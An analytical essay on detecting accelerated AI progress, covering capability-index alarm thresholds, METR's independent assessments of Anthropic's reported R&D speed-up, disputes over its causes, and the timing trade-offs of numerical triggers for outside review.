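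A threshold of five times the normal pace will rarely cause a false alarm. At a baseline of 16.4 points a year, it requires a gain of about 20 points in three months, compared with 4 at the normal pace, and errors of two points per score almost never produce a gain that large. But the threshold never detects a lasting doubling, even though Anterola and colleagues show that twice the pace for a year adds as much extra progress as five times the pace for three months, one year's worth in both cases. They deliberately chose their rule as a minimum that every company has already implicitly accepted, and companies can set stricter limits.

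### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's claims about acceleration more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews.

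METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Globaia reports that the pace on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from about 15 to 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Random error in the scores is an unlikely explanation, since even the lower end of the interval is well above 1. The baseline is a bigger worry, because Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 points a year, the same data would give a ratio of only 1.45. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

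According to Globaia, including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's models may have trailed the best ones in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 more accurate. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

Whether Anthropic has met its own test is still disputable. METR's best guess, again reported by Globaia, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Read literally, the policy compares the actual pace with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, so 1.7 falls short of a doubling. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be a doubling, and the policy also counts a doubling that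 Anthropic only expects. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is more guarded about the models Anthropic had in July. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

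Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR kept the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers speed up too, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

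### Why a break does not show its cause

A capability index combines everything that makes models better, so different causes can produce the same break. Effective compute is one way to express the total. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In a year at double the pace, it grows 81-fold. That could come from 27 times as much compute and the usual tripling of algorithmic efficiency, or from the usual tripling of compute and algorithms 27 times as efficient. Both give the same total, but only the second could be AI improving its own development.

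Separating the causes requires data on the inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which rules out one major alternative. The 80% share attributed to AI is much less certain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

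Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, the share of research that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia. The faster pace began in October 2025, so AI-led research can hardly have caused its first months. AI assistance to human researchers could have contributed, but METR thinks other causes also played a large role in late 2025.

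Even this measure shows only that AI's role and the pace of progress grew together. A company that makes faster progress for other reasons will have better models and will probably give them more work.

What happens next depends on why progress sped up. If the higher pace continues, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, Globaia reports. The data so far fit both possibilities. Writers at Scheme, whom Globaia also cites, consider a third, in which one larger training run caused a jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times. In that case, they would expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

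Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons grow with it. This is a good argument for measures that protect against more capable models in general, but a weaker one for measures that assume a feedback loop, such as restricting the use of AI in AI research.

### Alarms as triggers

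The main advantage of a numerical trigger is that people agree on it before they know whom it will affect. A company judging its own acceleration can find a reason to treat its latest model as an exception. With a public index and a fixed baseline, anyone can repeat the calculation. Anterola and colleagues also cite tests by Ho and colleagues in which the measured slope depended little on the choice of benchmarks.

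Critics can object that such an alarm comes too late, because a rate calculated from finished models measures what earlier tools and researchers achieved, before the newest model has contributed. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore treat their threshold as a minimum. Secrecy adds to the delay. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and an observer limited to public scores could not include them. If a reliable alarm takes 9 to 18 months, a doubled pace will have produced 18 to 36 months of normal progress by then.

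Lowering the threshold to get earlier warnings brings back the false alarms. If several of them lead to expensive pauses, companies and governments will probably stop responding to alarms before a real one comes. An alarm with 21% precision is a poor reason to pause but a reasonable one to give outside evaluators access to internal data, which can reveal unreleased models and rule out some causes of the alarm.

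Waiting for an alarm before granting that access would still waste time. McCandlish says Anthropic began arranging METR's review earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The review took 11 weeks, and at the doubled pace, about five months of normal progress would happen in that time. Regular access would remove most of that delay, and public alarms could prompt extra checks between scheduled reviews.
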